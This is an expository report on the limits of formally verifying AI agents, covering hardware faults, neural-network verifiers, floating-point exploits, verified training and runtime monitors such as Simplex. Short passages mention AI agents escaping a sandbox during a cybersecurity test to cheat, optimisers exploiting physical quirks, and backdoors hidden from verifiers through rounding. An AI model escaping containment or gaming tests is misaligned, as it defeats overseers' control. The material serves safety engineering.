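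A single flipped bit can make the cart brake much later than it should. If the cart stores its 50-centimetre braking limit as the binary number 110010, flipping the first digit changes the limit to 18. The cart then keeps driving until it is 18 centimetres from the wall, even though every instruction in its verified program runs correctly.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word, usually enough to repair one wrong bit and detect two. This stops most accidental errors, but researchers have shown that an attacker who flips three bits in the right places can get past it. Memory makers also added circuits that refresh the neighbours of heavily used rows, but a 2020 test of 42 newer modules with such protection still produced flips in 13. Engineers could instead include the effect in the formal model, so that a cell keeps its value only if the neighbouring rows open fewer than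 *N* times between refreshes. They could then prove that the memory controller enforces this limit. But they would have to measure *N*, which varies between modules.

Radiation can also flip bits, even when no unusual program is running. Neutrons produced by cosmic rays can disturb the charge in a circuit, as can particles from traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging. In a Belgian election in 2003, a voting computer gave one candidate 4,096 extra votes, which is 2¹², the change that one flipped bit would cause. Radiation is the usual explanation, although nobody could confirm it. Memory errors from all causes are common in large fleets of servers. A 2009 study of Google's servers found that more than 8 per cent of memory modules had at least one correctable error a year, mostly because of faulty hardware rather than radiation.

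Designers of critical systems often run several processors together and compare their outputs, which is one reason VIPER stopped when it detected an error. Suppose three processors vote on each command, and each has a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in a given hour. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail in the same hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. But if 1 per cent of failures have a cause that affects all three, such as a voltage surge, the chance of a joint failure is about 10⁻⁷, over 300 times higher. Voting also wouldn't catch a fault in a program that all three processors run, since they would all make the same mistake.

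### Leaks that leave every result correct

A processor can follow its instruction manual exactly and still reveal secrets. To save time, modern processors guess which way a program will branch and begin work on the guessed path. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, so the program's registers and memory look as if nothing had happened. But the discarded work may have brought data into the cache, a small memory that is faster to read than main memory. Another program can measure the difference in read times and work out what data the discarded instructions handled. Researchers disclosed the first attacks of this kind, Spectre and Meltdown, in January 2018, and found that they affected most of the world's fast processors.

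These leaks could let another program on the same chip learn the access code for a locked parcel, though they would not make the cart hit a wall. This could happen even if engineers had proved that the operating system keeps the two programs' memory apart, because such a proof usually concerns a model of the machine with no cache and no clock.

A failure rate per hour is of little use for such a flaw, because every chip of the same design leaks whenever an attacker creates the right conditions. Researchers connected with seL4 proposed a countermeasure called time protection. The operating system divides shared caches between programs, clears the state it can't divide whenever it switches programs, and makes each switch take a fixed time. This works only if the processor gives software a way to clear all of that state, and many processors don't. Other researchers have proposed that chip makers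 publish a formal contract listing everything a program's timing may reveal. A proof of secrecy could then rely on the contract, and engineers could check the processor's design against it.

### Chips that calculate wrongly

Even when a processor's design is flawless, manufacturing defects can make an individual chip calculate incorrectly. Engineers call this silent data corruption because the chip may give no warning. In 2021, engineers at Meta described a processor core that calculated 1.1⁵³, rounded down to a whole number, as 0 instead of 156, though it calculated other powers correctly. They found the fault because software used such a calculation to determine file sizes, so some files appeared to be empty and went missing.

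Google engineers reported a few such cores in every several thousand machines in the same year. If the chips in carts were equally unreliable, a fleet of 10,000 carts would probably include several with a bad core. Some defects appear only at certain temperatures or with certain data, and some develop with age, so a factory test can miss them. Operators of large fleets therefore test their processors repeatedly, attach checksums to data, and run important calculations on more than one core.

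Proof checkers run on ordinary chips, so a hardware defect could make one accept a false step. Cohn described how a standard format for proofs would let people elsewhere check the same proof with different programs on different machines. A random defect is very unlikely to make all of them accept the same false step, and using different programs also helps with faulty proof software.

### The circuit that became a radio

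The physical quirks described so far were accidents or the work of human attackers, but an optimiser can also find them by itself. MIRI describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects designs, to create an oscillator, a circuit that human engineers build with capacitors. One evolved design used no capacitors. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer.

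The search tried designs on real hardware and kept those that scored well, whatever the reason, so it needed no concept of radio. MIRI points out that tests on a simulated board would not have revealed the danger unless the programmers had thought to simulate radio reception. The evolved circuit would have stopped working in a room without the computer.

This matters for an agent because engineers usually measure how often a hardware assumption fails during ordinary use. Few ordinary programs open one memory row 139,000 times between refreshes, but a search over programs might keep one that did if the resulting bit flip raised its score. A failure rate measured on ordinary programs is therefore a poor guide to the rate for programs found by such a search. Krentsel and colleagues cite a case from July 2026 in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment,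 through software rather than physics, and broke into real systems in an attempt to cheat.

The severity of the problem depends on what the agent controls. Bird and Layzell's algorithm could connect components in ways no engineer would have chosen. A route planner that can only pick from a list of 50 routes has far fewer ways to affect the chip it runs on. If the designer also runs the planner on a separate processor from the brakes, they have better reason to rely on failure rates from ordinary use. Those rates would not apply to an agent that writes and runs its own machine code.

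### What a conditional guarantee is worth

Suppose a proof limits the cart's chance of a collision to 10⁻⁹ per hour, provided that ten assumptions hold. One is that the memory keeps its contents, another that the brakes work, and so on. Each has a chance of up to 10⁻⁵ of failing in any given hour. A collision can happen either while all ten hold or after at least one has failed, so

P(collision) ≤ 10⁻⁹ + 10 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁴ per hour.

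The ten assumptions account for nearly all of this figure, so a better proof, with a limit of 10⁻¹², would barely change it. The calculation doesn't require the failures to be independent, because adding the ten probabilities can't underestimate the chance that at least one occurs. For a fleet of 1,000 carts, the evidence would be compatible with a collision every ten hours.

The true rate may be much lower, since many failures are harmless. If engineers can show that at most one failure in 1,000 leads to a collision, the limit falls to about 10⁻⁷. They could gather evidence for this by flipping bits and disabling sensors in test carts. Or they could redesign the cart and prove that it stays within the 10⁻⁹ limit even if any one assumption fails. At least two assumptions would then have to fail in the same hour to push the cart past that limit. There are 45 pairs among ten assumptions, so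 if failures are independent, the limit is about 45 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁹, or 5.5 × 10⁻⁹. But a single shared cause with a chance of 10⁻⁶ per hour would raise the limit to about 10⁻⁶.

Testing can support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour but not one of 10⁻⁹. If something fails at a constant rate, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. A thousand carts can complete those hours in under two weeks, but they would need more than 340 years to show that the rate is below 10⁻⁹. A proof helps most here because it can rule out design errors that are too rare for any practical test to find, which leaves engineers free to test the brakes, memory and sensors separately.

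Some assumptions have no rate at all. Before 2018, the belief that discarded instructions leave no trace was false for every hour that an affected processor ran. If there is a 1 per cent chance that an assumption of this kind is wrong, more hours of uneventful driving may do little to reduce it, and all the carts share the same risk. It belongs in a separate term. Over *T* hours, the chance of a collision is at most

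*q* + *T* × 10⁻⁴,

where *q* is the chance that the model was wrong from the start. People can estimate *q* only by judgement, for example from how often researchers have found new effects in similar chips.

Cohn asked that anyone who calls a system verified state which behaviours the proof leaves out, how detailed its models are, and what it assumes about normal operation. The cart's makers could follow the same pattern and claim a collision rate of at most 10⁻⁴ per hour, with 95 per cent confidence, for mapped walls only. To have that confidence in all ten assumptions at once, they would need about 530,000 failure-free hours for each, and a way to detect failures that are normally silent. They would specify the make of processor and memory, the temperature range, and the condition that no untrusted program runs on the braking processor. They would also list the assumptions that nobody has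 measured, with an estimate of *q*. If they switched to a cheaper memory module, the proof would still hold for the design, but they would have to measure the memory's error rate again.

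## Can learned components be verified as they actually run?

The proofs about compilers, kernels and processors concern programs and circuits that people designed part by part. Many agents also contain a neural network, a long calculation whose constants, called weights or parameters, come from training on data. A verified compiler can translate the network's code faithfully, but the network's behaviour depends mostly on the weights, which no programmer chose. Engineers who want a theorem about a network have to analyse its weights, then check that the theorem still holds for the hardware's arithmetic.

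### Proving a property of a network

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines neural network verification in the usual way. Given a network Φ, a set X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs, a verifier tries to show that Φ(*x*) lies outside S for every *x* in X. In the most common case, local robustness, X contains every image that differs from a particular photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and S contains every output that would give the image a different label.

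A network consists of simple units called neurons. Each one adds up its inputs after multiplying them by weights, and many then apply the ReLU function, which replaces a negative result with zero. Suppose a network with two such neurons adjusts the cart's speed. Its input *x* is a sensor reading scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and its output *y* is a change in speed in metres per second:

h₁ = max(0, x)

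h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

The specification is that *y* stays below 0.6.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each neuron in turn. Here h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is too loose to prove the specification because it combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂. These values can't occur together, since h₁ reaches 1 only when *x* is 1, and then h₂ is also 1.

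Linear bounds account for how each neuron depends on *x*. Over the whole range, h₁ is at most (*x* + 1)/2, and h₂ is at least α(2*x* − 1) for any α the verifier chooses between 0 and 1. With α = 1/4, the two bounds combine to give *y* ≤ 0.75 for every *x*, which is better but still not enough.

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases:

1. If *x* ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ ≥ 0, so *y* ≤ 0.
2. If *x* ≥ 0, then h₁ = *x*. With α = 1/2, h₂ is at least *x* − 1/2, so *y* ≤ 1/2.

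Both bounds are below 0.6, which proves the specification. The second can't be improved, because *y* equals 0.5 when *x* is 0.5.

Some verifiers use zonotopes instead of pairs of lines. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of several fixed directions. Two neurons can share a direction, which records that they rise and fall together.

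Each neuron whose output could be either positive or zero may double the number of cases to check. The general problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast for every network. Good bounds help by settling many cases at once.

### From ACAS Xu to 2026

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an algorithm that extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities to handle ReLUs, splitting a neuron into cases only when necessary. They tried it on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Engineers had trained 45 small networks to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. One property Katz's team checked was that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must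 not advise that there is no conflict.

Each network has 300 neurons, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The networks are now a standard benchmark in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 pairs of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per pair.

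The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses optimised linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor (GPU). It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, including these:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
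| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems let only a single pixel change. The transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as large language models, are about 2,000 times smaller and much harder to verify. Kimi K2, a language model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of these transformers.

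Language models pose a further problem because their inputs are sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) rather than small ranges of numbers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box must try them all in the worst case. A practical proof would have to cover a set of prompts with some regular structure, such as all those that fit a given grammar.

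Training a network to be easy to verify makes proofs more practical but lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe such a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. It labels 57 per cent of the test images correctly, and for 35 per cent of the test images a verifier can prove that changing each pixel by up to 8/255 would not alter the correct label. Ordinary networks label well over 90 per cent correctly but have no such guarantee.

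Proving that a network is robust to small changes in its input also doesn't prove that it will avoid hitting people, because nobody has a formula that covers every image of a person. The taxiing benchmark avoids this problem by using a second network as an environment model, which generates camera images from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier analyses both networks as one, so it can check a rule about the aircraft's position rather than about pixels. The proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so there is still a gap between the model and the real world.

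Unlike the proofs about seL4 or CompCert, most of these results don't come with a proof that a small kernel can check, so people have to trust the verifier, which is itself a large program. In 2026, one tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Another, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the winner proved 123. That benchmark can hardly expose false proofs, because its designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, but ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that others can check.

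### Proofs about real numbers, programs that round

Most verifiers model the network using exact real numbers. Computers usually use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, and round after every operation. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested whether this difference can invalidate a proof.

They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, then checked them with MIPVerify, which is designed to find either a proof of robustness or a counterexample. They dimmed each test image until MIPVerify only just accepted it as robust. They then found the image within the permitted range that came closest to changing the label, and added random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding errors changed the label. Using 32 images from each set and five ways of running the network,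 they found images that contradicted the verifier in 82 of 320 cases. The fastest method on the GPU, which also rounds most heavily, produced 32 of these.

Jia and Rinard had looked for images right at the edge, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of verified images are unsafe. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, accepted 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones. In the two-neuron example, the proof leaves a margin of 0.1, and rounding in 32-bit arithmetic changes *y* by less than a millionth.

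A margin does not protect against errors if someone else can choose the weights. Jia and Rinard also built a network that fooled CROWN. In exact arithmetic, one of its neurons never rises above zero, but rounding can push it slightly higher, and later layers can multiply the error by ten million. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used rounding to hide a backdoor (a trigger that makes a network misbehave) from a verifier that is exact in theory. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeated their attack, but they expected other attacks to get past this defence.

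If a verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, the exact answer always lies between them. This isn't enough, because the deployed program may not produce the exact answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed this in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) by building networks that detect how a computer does its arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks fooled every verifier tested.

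Slides from Continental (2026), a car-parts maker that works with the group, give two of the detectors. The first calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because 32-bit numbers can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. The second adds 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Adding the ones first gives the exact sum, 2⁵³ + 2, but starting with 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³, because rounding removes each 1. A verifier that adds the ones first gets an interval that contains only 2⁵³ + 2, so it misses the value that a deployed network gets if it starts with 2⁵³.

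Ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights like these, so the attack matters most when a network comes from someone its users don't trust. The slides also announce a verifier that accounts for every order of addition.

### How a GPU changes the answer

The order of addition varies in ordinary use, even without an attacker. A network mainly multiplies thousands of pairs of numbers and adds the products. A GPU divides each sum among many processing units and combines the partial sums. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), software libraries divide the work differently depending on the type of GPU and the shape of the data. The circuits that multiply matrices also round in ways that NVIDIA doesn't document and that differ between generations of its chips.

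Servers add another source of variation because they process requests from several users in one batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the size of the batch affects how the GPU splits its sums, so the same request can get a different answer when the server is busier. If the warehouse ran its carts' vision network on a shared server, a cart's result could depend on how many other carts were sending pictures at the same time.

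The differences are usually tiny, but they can change a decision when two options have nearly equal scores. A language model set to choose the highest-scoring token may pick a different one, which can change everything it writes afterwards. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) notes that these differences arise when the batch size, the GPU type or the way a model is divided among GPUs changes. Low precision makes them larger because numbers are rounded more coarsely. For example, 256 + 1 rounds to 256 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI.

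Fixing the order of operations makes results repeatable, which gives a verifier a single calculation to analyse, but the results can still differ from exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps, so the program can round away any small error. Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem as long as no sum grows too large to store, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order.

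For the competition, Ladner and colleagues still compromise by checking each counterexample with the network running in one fixed version of a standard program. They concede that borderline cases could come out differently elsewhere.

### Compilers for tensor programs

Programs for neural networks work on tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of dimensions. Tensor compilers reorder and merge operations to make them faster, so a proof about the network must still hold after these changes. In 2024, Amanda Liu and colleagues published a compiler for a tensor language called ATL, with a proof in Coq that the loops it generates compute what the source program specifies. While working on the proof, they found an error in the compilation method they had published earlier. In 2025, a tool called TensorRight automatically proved that 115 of the rewrite rules in XLA, Google's tensor compiler,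 are correct for tensors of every size.

ATL's proofs treat numbers as exact reals, so the compiler can regroup a sum without changing its value. But regrouping can change a floating-point result, so the theorem does not guarantee that the compiled program gives the same digits as the source program.

CompCert preserves floating-point operations and their order. The cart's makers could write a small network in C, compile it with CompCert for an ordinary processor, and prove a bound that allows for each rounding step. Doing the same for a large network on a GPU would require a formal model of the GPU's circuits, and outsiders know how those circuits round only from experiments.

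### The program that does the training

Bugs can also enter before a network is finished. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI reported one in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly, using the score

R = r − βD,

where *r* is a predicted human rating, *D* measures how far the model has moved from its original style, and β sets the weight of that penalty. A change to the code reversed the sign of R. This would normally have rewarded gibberish, because straying from ordinary text would have raised the score. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model maximised −*r* − β*D*. It kept writing fluently while seeking the lowest possible ratings. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers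 were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had ended.

Errors in training code are often harder to spot than this one, because a network can learn fairly well from slightly wrong calculations. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) wrote a training system called Certigrad in the Lean proof assistant to rule out such errors. Training adjusts the weights along the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of error. Some models involve random choices, so the program can only estimate the gradient. Certigrad's main theorem is that these estimates are correct on average:

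E[estimated gradient] = gradient of E[loss].

They used it to train a model of handwritten digits about as efficiently as with TensorFlow, a standard machine-learning system. The theorem is about real numbers, but the program runs on floating-point numbers and uses an unverified library for matrix arithmetic.

CertRL, a Coq library that Vajjha and colleagues published in 2021, covers two methods for finding the best policy in an environment with finitely many states and known probabilities. Value iteration, one of the two, repeatedly updates its estimate of the future reward from each state. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9, an initial error of 100 points falls below 0.003 after 100 rounds. In 2025, Shangtong Zhang proved in Lean that Q-learning, which learns from experience without knowing the probabilities, also converges under standard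 conditions.

These theorems are about how well a procedure optimises the objective it is given. If an engineer had given Certigrad a loss with the wrong sign, it would still have computed the gradient of that loss correctly. A different proof could have caught OpenAI's bug, which was introduced when someone reorganised the code. An attempt to prove that the old and new versions computed the same score would have failed.

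Even with the right objective, verified training doesn't establish what the network will do in a new situation. A cart could learn from a million recordings, with every gradient correct, and still drive into glass if none of them showed glass. Certigrad's theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find good weights. CertRL proves convergence to the best policy, but only for methods that store a separate value for every state, which is impossible when the input is a camera image.

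### Extracting a program

Engineers can replace a network with ordinary code and verify the code instead. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes using machine learning to discover how to do a task, then extracting the method as code. In his example, a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time and keeps a memory, learns binary addition from examples. An automated tool analyzes the network and generates a Python program that does the same thing. Tegmark and colleagues then proved in Dafny, a language for verified programming, that the program adds all numbers correctly.

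The network has to remember only whether to carry a 1. To add 3 and 1, it reads the binary digits of 11 and 01 from the right:

| Digits | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| None left | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is binary 100, or 4. The extraction tool converts the network's memory into a small set of states and searches for a formula that links them. Michaud and colleagues (2024) tried it on 62 such tasks and obtained a correct program for 32.

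The resulting theorem is about the program, so people don't have to trust the network or the extraction tool. But the method needs a task with a compact algorithm and an exact specification, such as addition. Tegmark calls the example a toy. He expects that most of a large language model's parameters store facts, and that researchers could separate the facts from a much smaller set of algorithms to verify, but nobody has shown this for a large model.

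### Compact proofs

Another approach keeps the network and uses an understanding of how it works to shorten the proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tests this on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove a model's accuracy by trying them all. This quickly becomes impossible for longer inputs.

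The researchers worked out that the model gives much more weight to larger numbers and copies the one with the most weight to its output. If the largest number outweighs each of the others by enough, the model is right whatever their exact values, so a proof can cover many inputs together without checking each combination.

They compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model and usually guaranteed a lower accuracy. The main obstacle was noise in the weights, which follow the simple pattern only approximately. A proof has to assume that all the small deviations combine in the worst possible way, and these worst cases add up from one step to the next, even though in practice the deviations largely cancel.

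Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran three times as fast as trying all 14,400 possible inputs, a modest saving for such a small problem. The proofs guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) can handle a larger model because it proves less. It takes a finding about what one part of a network attends to and checks whether the finding holds in a small region around an input. It applies this check to single attention layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The certificates cover only individual layers and don't limit what the whole model can write.

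### Estimates without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) responds to the problem of noise by giving up on proof. Its researchers want to use a network's weights to calculate how often it will do something catastrophic, without waiting for that to happen in a test. They call such a calculation "mechanistic", which roughly means that it does not rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

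In one of ARC's examples, each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 540 even and 460 odd. Sampling would estimate the average score as 80/1,000, or 0.08. ARC's estimator presumes that the scores are balanced and unrelated, so it treats the unchecked scores as averaging zero, which gives 80/2³⁰, or about 0.00000007. Nobody has proved that the scores are unrelated in the required sense. If they are related, ARC expects that someone could find the reason and supply it to the estimator as advice.

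For a network, the estimator starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates summary statistics, such as the mean and variance, layer by layer. If the reading *x* in the two-neuron example followed a standard bell curve, h₁ would average 0.399 and h₂ 0.396, so *y* would average about 0.003. The calculation is exact for a single layer, but in deeper networks the method keeps only a limited number of statistics. ARC reports that the method estimates the average output of networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling.

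An estimator has an advantage over proof when a failure requires several things to go wrong together. Suppose the cart hits a person only if two parts of its network both miss them, and each part misses one person in 1,000. From these figures alone, a proof can only show that the rate of joint failures is at most one in 1,000, since both parts might miss the same people. An estimator that assumes the misses are independent gives a rate of one in a million. But if both parts miss anyone in dark clothing, that estimate could be too low by a factor of 1,000, and there is no guaranteed limit on its error.

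Training creates this kind of connection between parts, so an estimator for random weights isn't enough. ARC plans to watch a network as it trains, record each structure as it forms, and use these records to correct the estimate. It would then train the model further to reduce the estimated chance of catastrophe, but if the estimator has a flaw, this training could lower the estimate without making catastrophe less likely. Watching the training may be necessary because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn more from its finished code than from its inputs and outputs.

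Most of this plan doesn't exist yet. The ARC researcher who describes it says they don't fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and have spent little time on realistic inputs or on defining what counts as a catastrophe. If the method did work, the cart's makers could use its result to calculate the collision rate, but *q*, the part of the risk they can only judge, would have to include the chance that the estimator had missed something.

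## Can a runtime monitor replace a proof about the whole agent?

Engineers who can't prove anything useful about a large neural network can add a runtime monitor, which checks observations or proposed actions during operation and can trigger a safe response. Usually the monitor hands control to a fallback controller that is simple and has been proved safe. The agent then needs no proof of its own, because the monitor rejects any action from which the fallback controller could not recover. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues allows this design, since it lets the agent be an opaque network. Engineers still have to prove the monitor and the fallback controller correct, and that proof assumes a model of the surroundings.

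### A monitor for the cart

Suppose a trained network drives the cart towards a wall at speed *v*. The cart can accelerate at rate *A* and brake at rate *B*, and the monitor runs once every ε seconds. If the monitor approves acceleration, it can't intervene until the next cycle. By then:

1. The cart has travelled εv + Aε²/2.
2. Its speed has risen to v + Aε.
3. It needs a further (v + Aε)²/(2B) to stop.

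Adding the two distances gives the monitor's test. The cart may accelerate only if the distance to the wall is at least

v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

For a fast cart with *v* = 10 m/s, *B* = 5 m/s², *A* = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, this is 11.41 metres. A similar test for holding a steady speed requires 11 metres, and braking needs no test.

The proof concerns the margin *d* − v²/(2B), which is the room that would remain if the cart braked to a halt now. While the cart brakes, the distance *d* falls at rate *v*, and v²/(2B) falls at the same rate, so the margin stays constant. The tests ensure that a cycle without braking never makes the margin negative. So if the margin starts at zero or more, it never becomes negative, and the brakes can always stop the cart in time. No step of the proof depends on the network, so it holds for a network of any size.

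### Simplex

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the general design, called Simplex, in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Engineers had promoted the design as a way to upgrade industrial and defence systems without long shutdowns, since a simple old controller could take over if the new software failed. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

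Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify bubble sort, a simple but slow method, but not a complicated fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items through a verified component that prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any. A checker then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the system runs bubble sort instead. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort can take almost 500,000. The result is always correct, and would be even if a person did the first sort instead of a program.

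A control system usually can't check its answers this way, because nobody knows the correct command for each moment. Sha's solution checks only whether the simple controller could still keep the system stable after the command. If it might not, the monitor rejects the command. The Boeing 777 uses a version of this design, with a complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747. The aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Confidence in the older laws came from more than 25 years of use, which is different evidence from a formal proof.

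Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching mechanism, the simple controller runs on time, and it works despite every fault that the designers have assumed possible. If the cart's network could overwrite the monitor's memory or keep the processor busy for a second, the braking formula would be useless. Sha and his collaborators planned to build the simple controller as a circuit so that operating-system faults could not affect it.

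Engineers also have to find the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe. A short formula describes it for the cart, but many machines have no such formula. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates, functions whose value can't cross a certain threshold while the fallback controller is running. The cart's margin is a simple example. If the certificate covers only part of the true region, the monitor will intervene more often than necessary. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) criticises existing designs for guaranteeing safety only over small regions and without a deadline for recovery. It proposes a way to design fallback controllers that cover the largest possible region and recover in time.

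### Monitors derived from a proof

Engineers who write a monitor's formula by hand can get it wrong. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the formula from a model they have already proved safe. In the model, a controller repeatedly chooses an action, and differential equations describe how the physical system responds. The controller may choose any action that passes a test. In their example, a controller adjusts the flow into a water tank, and the test is that the flow must be at most (*m* − *x*)/ε, where *x* is the current level, *m* is the maximum, and ε is the time until the next cycle. With 0.2 litres of room left and half a second until the next cycle, the limit is 0.4 litres per second.

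A proof assistant called KeYmaera X turns the model into an arithmetic formula that compares two successive states of the system. It also proves that whenever the formula is true, the model could have moved from the first state to the second. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of self-driving cars, explains how this completes the safety proof while the machine runs:

1. The proof done in advance shows that every state the model can reach is safe.
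2. The monitor confirms that the model can reach the newly measured state from the previous one.
3. The newly measured state is therefore safe.

Simplex monitors mainly check the controller, while ModelPlex can also check whether the physical world behaves as the model predicts. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that this check is needed because proving a model safe doesn't make a real system safer if the model doesn't describe that system, as when someone proves a model of a bouncing ball safe and renames the file "car".

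The monitor checks the controller before the cart acts, but it can check the physical world only afterwards. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee that a fallback action will be safe only if the real system can depart from the model by no more than a known limit. Without such a limit, the monitor can still detect departures when it takes measurements, but it can miss any that happen between them.

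### A monitor in machine code

ModelPlex produces formulas about real numbers, but a processor has to evaluate them with finite-precision numbers. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proof to machine code for a small wheeled robot that must not hit obstacles. The robot may drive at any speed up to its top speed *V* if the distance ahead is at least ε*V*, where ε is the cycle time. Otherwise it must stop. With a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and a cycle time of 0.22 seconds, the minimum distance is 5.5 centimetres.

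Their software links four steps:

1. KeYmaera X proves the model safe and generates a controller with a monitor and a fallback.
2. A theorem in the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant justifies replacing each real number with a pair of 32-bit whole numbers that lie on either side of it. If rounding makes the result of the monitor's test uncertain, the fallback takes over.
3. A proof in HOL4 shows that a CakeML program correctly carries out the controller.
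4. The verified CakeML compiler translates the program into machine code.

The final theorem covers the robot for as long as the program reports no departure from the model and doesn't run out of memory. It assumes that the sensors and motors work as specified and that the untrusted driving software can't alter the monitor's memory. It also depends on the correctness of about 12,000 lines of code at the core of the two general-purpose proof assistants, a hand-written parser, and an arithmetic solver.

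In the tests, the robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle. One version of the driving software was correct, and another sped up dangerously as it got close. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed it, and when it approached, the robot stopped before reaching it. The experiment shows that the monitor is fast enough for real hardware and doesn't make the robot stop needlessly far away, but it tested only one slow robot driving in a straight line.

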